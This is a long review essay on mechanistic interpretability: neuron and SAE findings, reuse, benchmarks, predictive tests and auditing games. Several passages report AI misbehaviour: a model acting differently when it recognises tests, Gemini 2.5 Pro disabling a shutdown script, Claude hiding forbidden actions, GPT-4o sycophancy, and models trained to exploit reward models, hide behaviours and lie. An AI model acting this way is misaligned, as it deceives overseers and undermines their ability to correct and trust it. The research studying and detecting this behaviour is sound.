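The essay went viral before the companion paper existed. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary also cites three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

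These objections are mostly about what the essay's claims imply. Someone can accept everything it claims about InceptionV1 and still agree with all three critics. Hilton's figure is hard to assess without a way to measure understanding as a percentage, but knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far.

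Another reply is that a description may fit a neuron on ordinary text but not in unfamiliar situations, just as the BERT neuron's pattern vanished on another dataset. This matters because people took up mechanistic interpretability partly to catch unexpected behaviour in such situations, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability and benefits if customers believe models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes outside checks more valuable, though it isn't evidence that the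 findings are wrong. Shone and Dunlap's work is a useful check because Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote the alternative to neurons. They also tested neurons as practical tools. In their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods did.

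### Outcomes

| Claim | Deciding evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that prefer one class matter most to a classifier | Ablating them does no special damage, and networks trained to have less selectivity can do as well or better | Refuted |
| A famous InceptionV1 neuron responds to two unrelated things | Cat faces and car fronts share the V shape that it detects | Refuted |
| InceptionV1 hides a car feature among dog neurons for later use | No later neuron reads the combination | Refuted |
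| InceptionV1's last layer is unreadable because the network ran out of neurons | A better design of the same size, with the same data, is readable | Refuted |
| Language-model neurons are too tangled to study directly | Several teams have described and used them, though some are polysemantic | Narrowed |
| Language models compute in superposition | Researchers disagree, and no experiment has settled it | None yet |
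| About 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | Only Goodfire's preliminary audit | None yet |

The verdicts on InceptionV1 rest mainly on Cammarata's own reanalysis. They could still change if someone found a neuron that takes the car combination as input.

Most of the field's other findings never relied on superposition. The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads, the accounts of modular addition come from networks that researchers could test on every input, and a probe can read a property whether or not features overlap. The disappointing results for SAEs also remain valid, because they measure how SAEs performed and don't depend on why people built them.

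### A correction after six years

This correction is progress by the same rule that counted the refutation of guided backpropagation as progress. People now know that two well-known examples don't show what they seemed to, and that a network's design can make its neurons hard to read. They could find this out because the original claims were specific and the original network was still available, two advantages that Meehl's psychologists seldom had.

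By the risk test, the delay counts against the field, because it built on a claim that it had never put at risk. The claim about the car circuit implied that some later neuron reads the combination, and anyone with the network's weights could have looked for one in 2020. Chan's warning in 2024 gave people another reason to look. Even the lack of a second example should have made researchers suspicious after a few years, given how many of them were searching for circuits.

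The effect of the mistake is harder to judge. Cammarata says that this evidence convinced much of the field, including him. But the toy networks and the unreadable neurons in Bricken and colleagues' transformer gave researchers separate reasons to try SAEs, so they might well have tried them anyway. If superposition turns out to be common in language models, the error did little more than give the field a misleading illustration. If it doesn't, researchers spent several years building tools to untangle neurons that they could have studied directly.

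Some readers also quickly accepted the new account on the strength of vivid examples, although the essay was presented as a working hypothesis and its technical evidence was not yet out. "Zoom In" had persuaded people in much the same way. This time, though, an outside group tested part of the evidence on 23 models within three weeks of its release.

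## Reuse: who builds on earlier findings

Many researchers built on the idea of superposition before anyone rechecked the two examples that had helped to spread it, so heavy reuse isn't always a good sign. Its value as evidence depends on how much the later work relies on the earlier finding being true.

### Four degrees of reuse

Suppose a paper finds that one attention head in a certain model copies "not" onto the next adjective. Later researchers could reuse this finding in four ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

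| Degree | What the later researchers do | If the finding were false |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Mention it in an introduction | Nothing in their own work would change |
| Tool | Use the code that found the head to study sarcasm | Their result about sarcasm could still be right |
| Assumption | Study how the head forms during training, taking its job for granted | Their conclusions would be wrong, but they might not notice |
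| Dependence | Build a model with a shortcut for copying "not", and measure whether it handles negation better | The shortcut would probably not help, and they would notice |

Only dependence is good evidence for the finding, because only there would a mistake show up. How good it is depends on how likely the later work was to succeed anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

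Suppose someone initially gives the finding a 50% chance of being true. If the shortcut has an 80% chance of helping when the finding is true and a 10% chance when it is false, a success raises their confidence to 89%. If the shortcut has a 70% chance of helping even when the finding is false, perhaps because extra parameters help any model, a success raises their confidence only to 53%.

The fact-editing work by Meng and colleagues seemed to depend on knowing where the model stores a fact, but edits often worked in other layers too, so their success was weak evidence about the location. Most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assumes that networks store features in superposition. Training an SAE doesn't test that assumption, because it produces a dictionary of features whether or not the assumption is true.

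### What citations show

The largest study of the field's influence is *From Insights to Actions* (2024), by Marius Mosbach and colleagues. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers. It includes every paper from 2018 to 2023 at two leading language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, along with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. They also surveyed 138 researchers and labelled 556 papers by hand.

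Researchers outside the subfield often cited work on interpretability and analysis, and this work was central in the graph. Survey respondents considered it important and reported relying on its findings and vocabulary. The hand-labelled papers give a better idea of the degree of reuse. Many new methods grew out of interpretability findings, but the most influential papers outside the subfield cited such findings without being driven by them, so they reach only the citation level on the scale above.

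The study includes some work outside interpretability, because "analysis" also covers tests of a model's behaviour that don't look inside it. It also leaves out some interpretability research. Until mid-2023, researchers who called their work mechanistic shared most of it on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). A graph that starts from conference papers will therefore miss a lot of the early research on circuits.

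### A shared benchmark

Mechanistic researchers have also begun to compare their methods on common tests. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers five models and four tasks, including the indirect-object task. In one track, *circuit localisation*, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task, regardless of what they do. In the other, the *causal variable* track, the researcher names something the model might compute along the way, and the method has to find it in the model's activations.

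Two kinds of method did best at finding circuits. *Mask optimisation* learns how much of each component to keep so that the task still works with few components left. *Attribution patching* is a shortcut for ordinary patching, which needs a separate run for every component. It estimates the effect of each swap from a derivative:

$$\Delta F \approx (a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{orig}})\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

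Here $F$ is the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits, and $a$ is a component's activation. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all components at once. Simonyan and colleagues took the same kind of derivative in 2013, but with respect to pixels. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, but circuit researchers now use gradient-based attribution too. Its estimates are easier to check in circuit research, because researchers can carry out the swap and compare the result.

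In the causal variable track, the best method was *distributed alignment search*, or DAS. It patches several directions at once and learns which directions to patch:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R^\top R\,(h'-h)$$

The activation $h$ comes from the original input and $h'$ from another. The rows of $R$ are the learned directions. When $R$ has a single row, this is the one-direction patching that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. Training adjusts $R$ until the swaps change the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

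SAE features did no better in this track than the model's own neurons. DAS trains on examples of the swaps it is tested on, so one would expect it to beat SAEs, which are trained without the task. Failing to beat neurons counts more against SAEs than losing to DAS does, because using neurons requires no extra training.

*MIB* concludes that the field has made real progress because newer methods generally score higher and recover known findings. The higher scores are evidence that methods have accumulated. Recovering known findings is a stronger kind of reuse because it treats an earlier result as the correct answer, but that result can contain mistakes. The published indirect-object circuit, for example, is incomplete, so a method that reproduced it exactly would also reproduce its omissions.

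### Tools that travel between laboratories

In 2025 Anthropic released code for *circuit tracing*, the method of linking transcoder features into a graph. That August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode (which runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia) jointly published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, after applying the method and variants of it to small open models. Rival companies rarely work this closely on one technique. A known gap in the method is that its graphs take each head's attention pattern as given and don't show why the head attended to those tokens.

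A more recent tool changed hands several times within a year. The *J-lens*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It relies on Jacobians, tables of derivatives that record how small changes at one point in the model affect another, and averages them over many positions in text. A post on the forum LessWrong then proposed the R-lens, which computes the derivatives using layerwise relevance propagation (LRP). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October describes the J++ lens, which adopts this change and adds another. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian $J_c$ to each:

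$$J_{\text{J-lens}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i,\qquad J_{\text{J++}}=\sum_c w_c\,J_c$$

The learned weights $w_c$ mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor.

LRP dates from the years of saliency maps, and its maps of images do badly under the randomisation test. Its usefulness here shows that people can find a second use for a technique after coming to doubt the first, but it doesn't support the old claim that those maps explain an image classifier. Shone and Dunlap used J-lens readings to help choose neurons for detecting harmful text, so the J-lens has also contributed to other research.

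### Did findings lead to better models?

Engineering is the best place to check whether later work depends on earlier findings, because a wrong idea about a network should lead to a disappointing product. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved AI models by listing cases where he thinks it has. He gives each case only a few words, so readers have to check the later papers to see whether the finding was responsible for the improvement.

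His oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used DeconvNet to turn the internal activations of a prize-winning image classifier into pictures. They noticed that the first layer was missing patterns of medium fineness, and that the second contained jagged artefacts because the first layer's filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. They made those filters smaller and halved the step, and the new network was more accurate. The diagnosis led directly to the change, although an engineer might have found the better settings by trial and error. Nie and colleagues later showed that DeconvNet's pictures are a poor guide to why a network chose a class. But such pictures can help to show how much detail the early layers preserve, which is what Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know.

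#### Copying from context

Potts also credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models. These carry a summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token, so they need less computation than transformers on long texts. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues found that existing state space models did badly on simple tasks modelled on what induction heads do, such as recalling which token had followed an earlier one. They designed a new layer, H3, to remember recent tokens and compare them with later ones. On ordinary web text, H3 came within 0.4 of a transformer in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.

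*Zoology* (2023) compared transformers with a related group of models that need less compute, and attributed 82% of the performance gap to recalling things mentioned earlier in the text. It led to a design called Based, which Potts also lists. If copying from context mattered little for prediction, H3 would have solved the exercises but still done badly on ordinary text.

H3's design depended on only part of the finding about induction heads. Its designers needed to know that good language models copy from context, but much less about how two attention heads cooperate to do it. Researchers had also used recall exercises for years before anyone described induction heads. H3's success was measured in perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. The claim about induction heads held up when in-context learning was measured by the loss, so the designers had built on the sound part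 of it.

#### Spare patches as scratch space

*Register tokens* are a stronger example. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that about 2% of patches in some large models had abnormally large activations, mostly in plain background. Using probes, they found that these patches held less information than others about their own position and pixels, but more about the image as a whole. They concluded that the model was using redundant patches as scratch space.

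They therefore trained models with a few blank tokens added to the input, and the abnormal patches disappeared. The models' attention maps became much cleaner, and the models did as well as before or better on other tasks. The large activations had moved to the new tokens, which suggests that they were not a meaningless by-product.

In 2025 Nick Jiang and colleagues traced the large activations to a small set of neurons. They redirected those neurons' activity to one extra blank token and got much the same benefit without retraining the models. Research should accumulate this way, with one team explaining an oddity and using the explanation to fix it, and another working out more of the mechanism and finding a fix that takes less compute.

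#### A broad definition of interpretability

Potts's remaining examples support his case less well. He credits causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, with better methods for steering language models. One of these is ReFT, a 2024 method that he helped to develop. It takes the DAS formula and learns what to write into the chosen directions instead of copying it from another input:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

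On the scale above, ReFT reuses a tool, because it would work just as well if every claim anyone had used DAS to make about a model were false.

Potts also argues that all major innovations in AI come from close analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counts informal analysis as interpretability. One example is the replacement of fixed labels for each token's position with methods that handle much longer texts. A definition this broad includes the work of any careful engineer, so interpretability could hardly fail to be useful.

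Potts concedes more about AI safety, where he wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits or activations.

### Rediscovery

Researchers who don't know the earlier literature can't build on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied language models in parallel. The older one grew out of academic natural language processing and has had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The mechanistic community turned from image networks to language models around 2021, and many of its members came from outside the field because they were worried about AI risk. Popular introductions often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. One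 well-known guide credited patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper, although two teams had already used it on neural networks in 2020.

Their evidence for the friction between the groups is mostly social media complaints by members of the older community, to which both of them have ties. It doesn't measure how often people repeated old work. They also credit the newcomers with testing causal claims more often, and with explaining how pairs of attention heads work together when earlier studies had mostly described single heads.

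Sparse autoencoders are the best-known case of reuse. In 2017 Anant Subramanian and colleagues introduced SPINE, a sparse autoencoder trained on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that language researchers then used to represent words. People were shown a few words that scored high on one dimension and one word that didn't, and they picked out the odd word much more often with SPINE's vectors than with the original ones.

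The mathematics is older still. K-SVD, a method from 2006, takes a table of data $X$ and looks for a dictionary $D$ and codes $Z$ that solve

$$\min_{D,\,Z}\ \lVert X-DZ\rVert^2\quad\text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in each column of } Z$$

A TopK SAE has the same goal as K-SVD, under the same limit. The main difference is that the SAE computes the codes in one pass through an encoder, while K-SVD alternates between improving the codes and improving the dictionary. Anthropic's researchers knew they were working in this tradition and called their method dictionary learning, so "rediscovery" is a little unfair to them.

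Researchers took up earlier methods more readily than the warnings about them. In the same period, mathematicians had worked out the conditions under which data determine a dictionary uniquely, but SAE researchers established only in 2025 how little two runs of the same SAE agree. Language researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that many probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Researchers didn't run the comparable test on SAE interpretability scores until 2025, when SAEs were already the field's most fashionable method.

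The division has since narrowed. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, helped create *MIB*, and BlackboxNLP based a public competition on it in 2025.

### Outcomes

| Claim | Deciding evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Language models need to copy from earlier text to predict well | Designs aimed at copying came much closer to transformers | Confirmed |
| Vision transformers use spare patches as scratch space | Blank tokens took over the job, and a second team found the neurons responsible | Confirmed |
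| SAE features locate what a model computes better than single neurons do | No better across the tasks in MIB | Refuted |
| Other language researchers make little use of interpretability findings | Many methods grew out of them, but the most influential papers mostly just cite them | Narrowed |

### What the laboratories kept

A change of direction at Google DeepMind shows which earlier results its researchers still consider worth using. In December 2025 its mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from a safety problem and measuring progress on a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models that stands in for the real goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

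Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector.

The experiment depended on an earlier finding, though not one about a particular circuit. It needed a concept to correspond, at least roughly, to a direction that one can add or subtract. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors partly to the word vectors of 2013, which had a similar property:

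$$v(\text{king})-v(\text{man})+v(\text{woman})\approx v(\text{queen})$$

The subtraction would have done nothing useful if this didn't carry over to language models. Researchers have refined the idea for more than a decade, through word vectors, probes and steering, and it may be the most widely reused finding in the field. Interpreting the 8% also requires assuming that subtracting the vector didn't cause misbehaviour in some other way, so comparisons with random vectors matter here too.

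Findings about specific mechanisms fared worse. Nanda, Engels and colleagues leave toy models and GPT-2 small off their list of promising settings because these models' quirks may not generalise, and they hold projects on them to a higher standard. Most of the field's best-tested results, including the indirect-object circuit and the accounts of modular addition, come from such models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also think that interpretability currently contributes to safety mostly through methods, because few facts about today's models will be directly useful for future ones. In retrospect, they value their own study of how models recognise people and things they can recall facts about more as evidence that SAEs can discover something than for what it revealed about false answers.

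Sometimes researchers needed no interpretability findings. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

The team says it can't rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time, so for this team the goal counts as dropped rather than refuted. The team openly explained why it gave up the goal, and acknowledged that it had learned little about the promise of SAEs in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. One reader thanked Nanda for this openness because "most people pivot quietly".

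Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the former agenda as fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new research describing a model's thinking at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Another is that Claude has attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what it was "thinking" at the time.

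The new tools still owe something to the old agenda. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the basic design of an autoencoder but replaced the dictionary with English. One copy of the language model, $V$, describes an activation $x$ in words, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces

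$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-R(V(x))\rVert^2$$

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the new tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team included Kantamneni, who had led the study that found disappointing results for SAEs on 113 tasks, and Marks, who had defended SAEs. They seem to have learned from that dispute. The tool's training doesn't reward descriptions for being accurate, so the team checked its case studies with other methods. It also compared AI agents that had the tool with baselines on an auditing task, and the agents with the tool did better.

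Anthropic has not dropped SAEs altogether either. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June calls them a valuable tool and introduces a new variant. Since changing direction, both laboratories have kept the methods and the habit of using baselines more than the findings about particular circuits.

### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the DeepMind post within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that knowing the mechanism matters most when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming, and that real understanding is more likely to carry over to future models. As evidence of progress, he cited his team's work training small transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. These networks had much simpler circuits than ordinary ones, though the team had not yet scaled them up very far. The team reused ablation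 to find the circuits, but studied a new kind of network, so ambitious research can also fail to build on earlier findings.

Cammarata wants to return to the field's original programme of studying a network's own neurons and circuits, which he describes as "rapid normal science", now with AI agents running the experiments. This would make use of the early work on image networks again, except for the two examples he withdrew.

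Other critics object to proxy tasks themselves. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods need more resources than simple ones, yet must outperform them on the same tasks. It concludes that the methods that survive are the ones that scored well, which may not be the ones that produced understanding. The DeepMind team partly sympathizes and thinks some of the field should keep doing basic science. But it believes researchers are already more drawn to such work than its results justify, and it suggests pausing after about two weeks to check whether an exploration is making progress.

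The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task for projects that aim at understanding. Someone who has traced a circuit would then have to predict what the model will do in a case nobody has tried, rather than outperform a steering vector.

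## Prediction: does an explanation forecast behaviour it was not built on?

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, so steering a model without predicting anything could meet their definition. Prediction is a better test of an explanation, since steering can work even if the account of the mechanism is wrong. Two of the goals they set for the field are to predict how a model will act in situations nobody has tried and when it will learn a particular ability. Researchers have tested predictions about new situations in several ways, and the results depend heavily on what they compare the predictions with.

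### Four kinds of held-out test

Suppose a team studies how a model classifies 500 short film reviews in English and proposes an explanation. Other researchers could test the explanation on four kinds of held-out behaviour.

| Held-out behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| New inputs of the same kind | The verdicts on 500 more short English reviews |
| Inputs of a different kind | The verdicts on long reviews, or on reviews in French |
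| New interventions | What happens when someone ablates a head that the team never touched |
| Unknown traits of the whole model | Whether somebody has secretly trained the model to favour one film studio |

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a team that thinks the model just counts positive and negative words may predict its behaviour well on the short reviews but badly on the sarcastic ones. Researchers looking for an unknown trait start without an explanation and have to come up with one.

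### Added predictive value

A prediction score means little until one subtracts what people could have predicted anyway:

$$\text{added value} = \text{score with the explanation} - \text{best score from behaviour alone}$$

"Behaviour" here covers the model's inputs, its outputs and the probabilities it gives to them.

Suppose a model sorts a shop's emails into complaints and questions and is right 95% of the time. Volunteers read an explanation of the model, then correctly predict its decisions on 94 of 100 new emails. Volunteers who never saw the explanation also get 94 right, because they read each email and decide for themselves whether it is a complaint. The explanation didn't improve the predictions, so this test can't show that it is true, though it might be.

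A better test would use 50 emails that the model sorts correctly and 50 that it gets wrong. Volunteers who just read the emails would then score about 50. If volunteers given the explanation scored 70, the explanation would have added 20 points.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) balanced their test in this way. They tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students. One was LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one input, giving each word or fact a score, much as a saliency map does. The students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. They never saw explanations for the inputs they were predicting, since these can give the answer away. In a second version, they predicted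 the model's output on an altered input.

For a model that guessed from census records whether someone earned over $50,000, LIME raised the students' accuracy at predicting the model's output by 11.25 percentage points, from about 71%. For a model that classified film reviews, LIME raised their accuracy by 0.99 points, from about 63%, which could easily be chance. None of the other eight combinations of method and data gave a clear improvement. Even the census result is uncertain, because ten comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The students' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict which ones would help them.

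People may do better the second time simply because they have practised. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by assigning each of their 1,150 participants to only one condition. They tested six kinds of saliency map on three image classifiers. Some participants got a sham map, computed from the image without using the network, in case any coloured map makes people pay more attention.

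Colin and colleagues reported their results as ratios to the baseline. Their accuracy figures, averaged over three rounds, give the following added values in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy with no map | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM | Sham map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | +4.0 | +20.9 | −3.0 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | +9.6 | +7.4 | +1.6 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | +0.1 | −6.3 | −3.8 |

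The husky classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow, and a map that highlights snow makes this obvious. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which parts of an image the network relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights both foxes' ears, people still don't know which ear shape leads the network to classify an image as a kit fox. They also found that the standard measures of a map's faithfulness to the network poorly predicted how much the map helped people.

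#### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow, so researchers have begun to use language models in their place. *ALMANACS* (2023) used this method to compare four kinds of explanation, including integrated gradients and attention. Averaged over all topics, the language model predicted behaviour no better with any of these explanations than without one.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a benchmark that Antonin Poché helped create a year earlier, and finds problems with the stand-ins. A stand-in that was told only the task and the class names still predicted over 70% of the model's outputs on several datasets. Half of the test cases were mistakes by the model, so the stand-in must have predicted at least 40% of those mistakes without any information about the model. Explanations improved its predictions only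 a little. In one task about professions, an explanation that linked dentists with teeth and one that mainly mentioned professors and scholarship led to the same average score, 0.712.

As a safeguard, the original benchmark replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1". But an explanation can then score well by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues added a fake method that did only this, and it beat every real method. A stand-in's score therefore needs two baselines, one with no explanation and one with an explanation that only reveals what the labels stand for.

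### Scoring a neuron's description

Researchers can also predict what a single neuron will do. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the description to simulate each neuron's activation on every token of some test passages. The description's score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

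OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later tested 300 of these descriptions, each of which had scored at least 0.8, on new sentences. When a sentence fitted the description, the neuron was active only 64% of the time. The descriptions covered half of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

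A description can score well and still be wrong because the score uses only ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to "2000". The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is

$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

so the false description would nearly always get full marks. Within the 300, the score had almost no relationship to accuracy on the new sentences (a correlation of −0.1), although all 300 scores were high to begin with, which makes any relationship harder to see.

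Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tried new interventions. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer. They found little or no such effect. The neurons might still contribute to the answer, since changing one would do little if many contribute together. But the descriptions were a poor guide to what an intervention would do. A more relevant test of Goodfire's recent neuron descriptions put the simulated activations back into the model.

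*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also objects that a feature's low score doesn't show whether the feature has no simple meaning or the language model described it badly.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

The best evidence that knowing a mechanism helps predict behaviour comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, using mechanisms that earlier researchers had described.

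In the indirect-object task, for example, the model must work out whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Huang, Tao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry this information. They then took a new sentence, patched its activations along those directions into sentences the model handles correctly, and checked whether the output changed as expected. If the new sentence's answer is the second name, the model should now complete the other sentences with their own second names. If it doesn't, it probably hasn't used its usual mechanism on the new sentence, and its answer there may be wrong.

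They compared this with several baselines. The strongest one that uses only behaviour is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The scores below are AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column shows the best score from four confidence measures.

| Task and change | Mechanism | Confidence | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, familiar sentences | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.064 |
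| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.230 |
| Is a price within a range? Unusual currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.225 |
| Recalling facts, prompt in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.031 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.040 |

The mechanism improved prediction most when the inputs were unfamiliar and researchers understood the mechanism well. Confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785) on familiar multiple-choice questions, where researchers know only a small part of the mechanism. The patching method did best in eight of ten unfamiliar settings.

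This is also a strong case of reuse, because the forecasts would probably have failed if the earlier account of the indirect-object task had been badly wrong. But the method requires a task with right answers and a known mechanism, and it doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give.

Probes trained without knowledge of a mechanism may not transfer as well. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four open models, using examples in which a prompt had told the model to deceive. With 3,000 examples, a probe that used one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new lies of this kind, compared with 0.90 for a detector that used no hidden layers. That detector is a rather weak baseline because it used only a compressed count of the words, and a language model reading the conversation might have done better.

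The average AUROC of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. For one kind, it was close to 0.5 on two of the models, and access to the hidden layers made the probes worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a trait into a model and another team has to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated scorers used in training, and to hide this aim. Three of the four auditing teams found the trait. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. Because there were so few teams and the successful ones had both kinds of extra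 access, we can't tell how much access to the model's internals helped.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour and won if any of them was right.

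The agent won 35.5% of the time by chatting alone. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the audited model's internals. With this tool, a second language model wrote many document openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Five tools did read or change the model's activations. Their average added value depended on how the researchers had trained the audited models:

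| How the models learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Added value over chatting |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Milder | +6.7 points |
| From example conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses cancel out almost exactly. One tool caused much of the losses. It steered models towards honesty, but they often confessed to things they hadn't done, and the agent followed the false leads. Without it, the other four tools would have added roughly three points on average, still far less than the 22.5 points from the document openings.

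SAEs helped little overall, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe one success, with a model that quietly opposed AI regulation. The agent discovered this opposition in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) had already tested this tool on auditing tasks very different from its training. But Sheshadri and colleagues had used 12 of the 56 models, including this one, to develop their tools. Six of the 14 models in the group with the 6.7-point gain were also development models, so part of that gain may come from models that were not held out.

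The agent may be partly to blame. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have understood the clue. It might also learn more from chatting, so a future comparison would have to use the better agent in both conditions. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design, in which auditors receive the same information except for what each tool provides.

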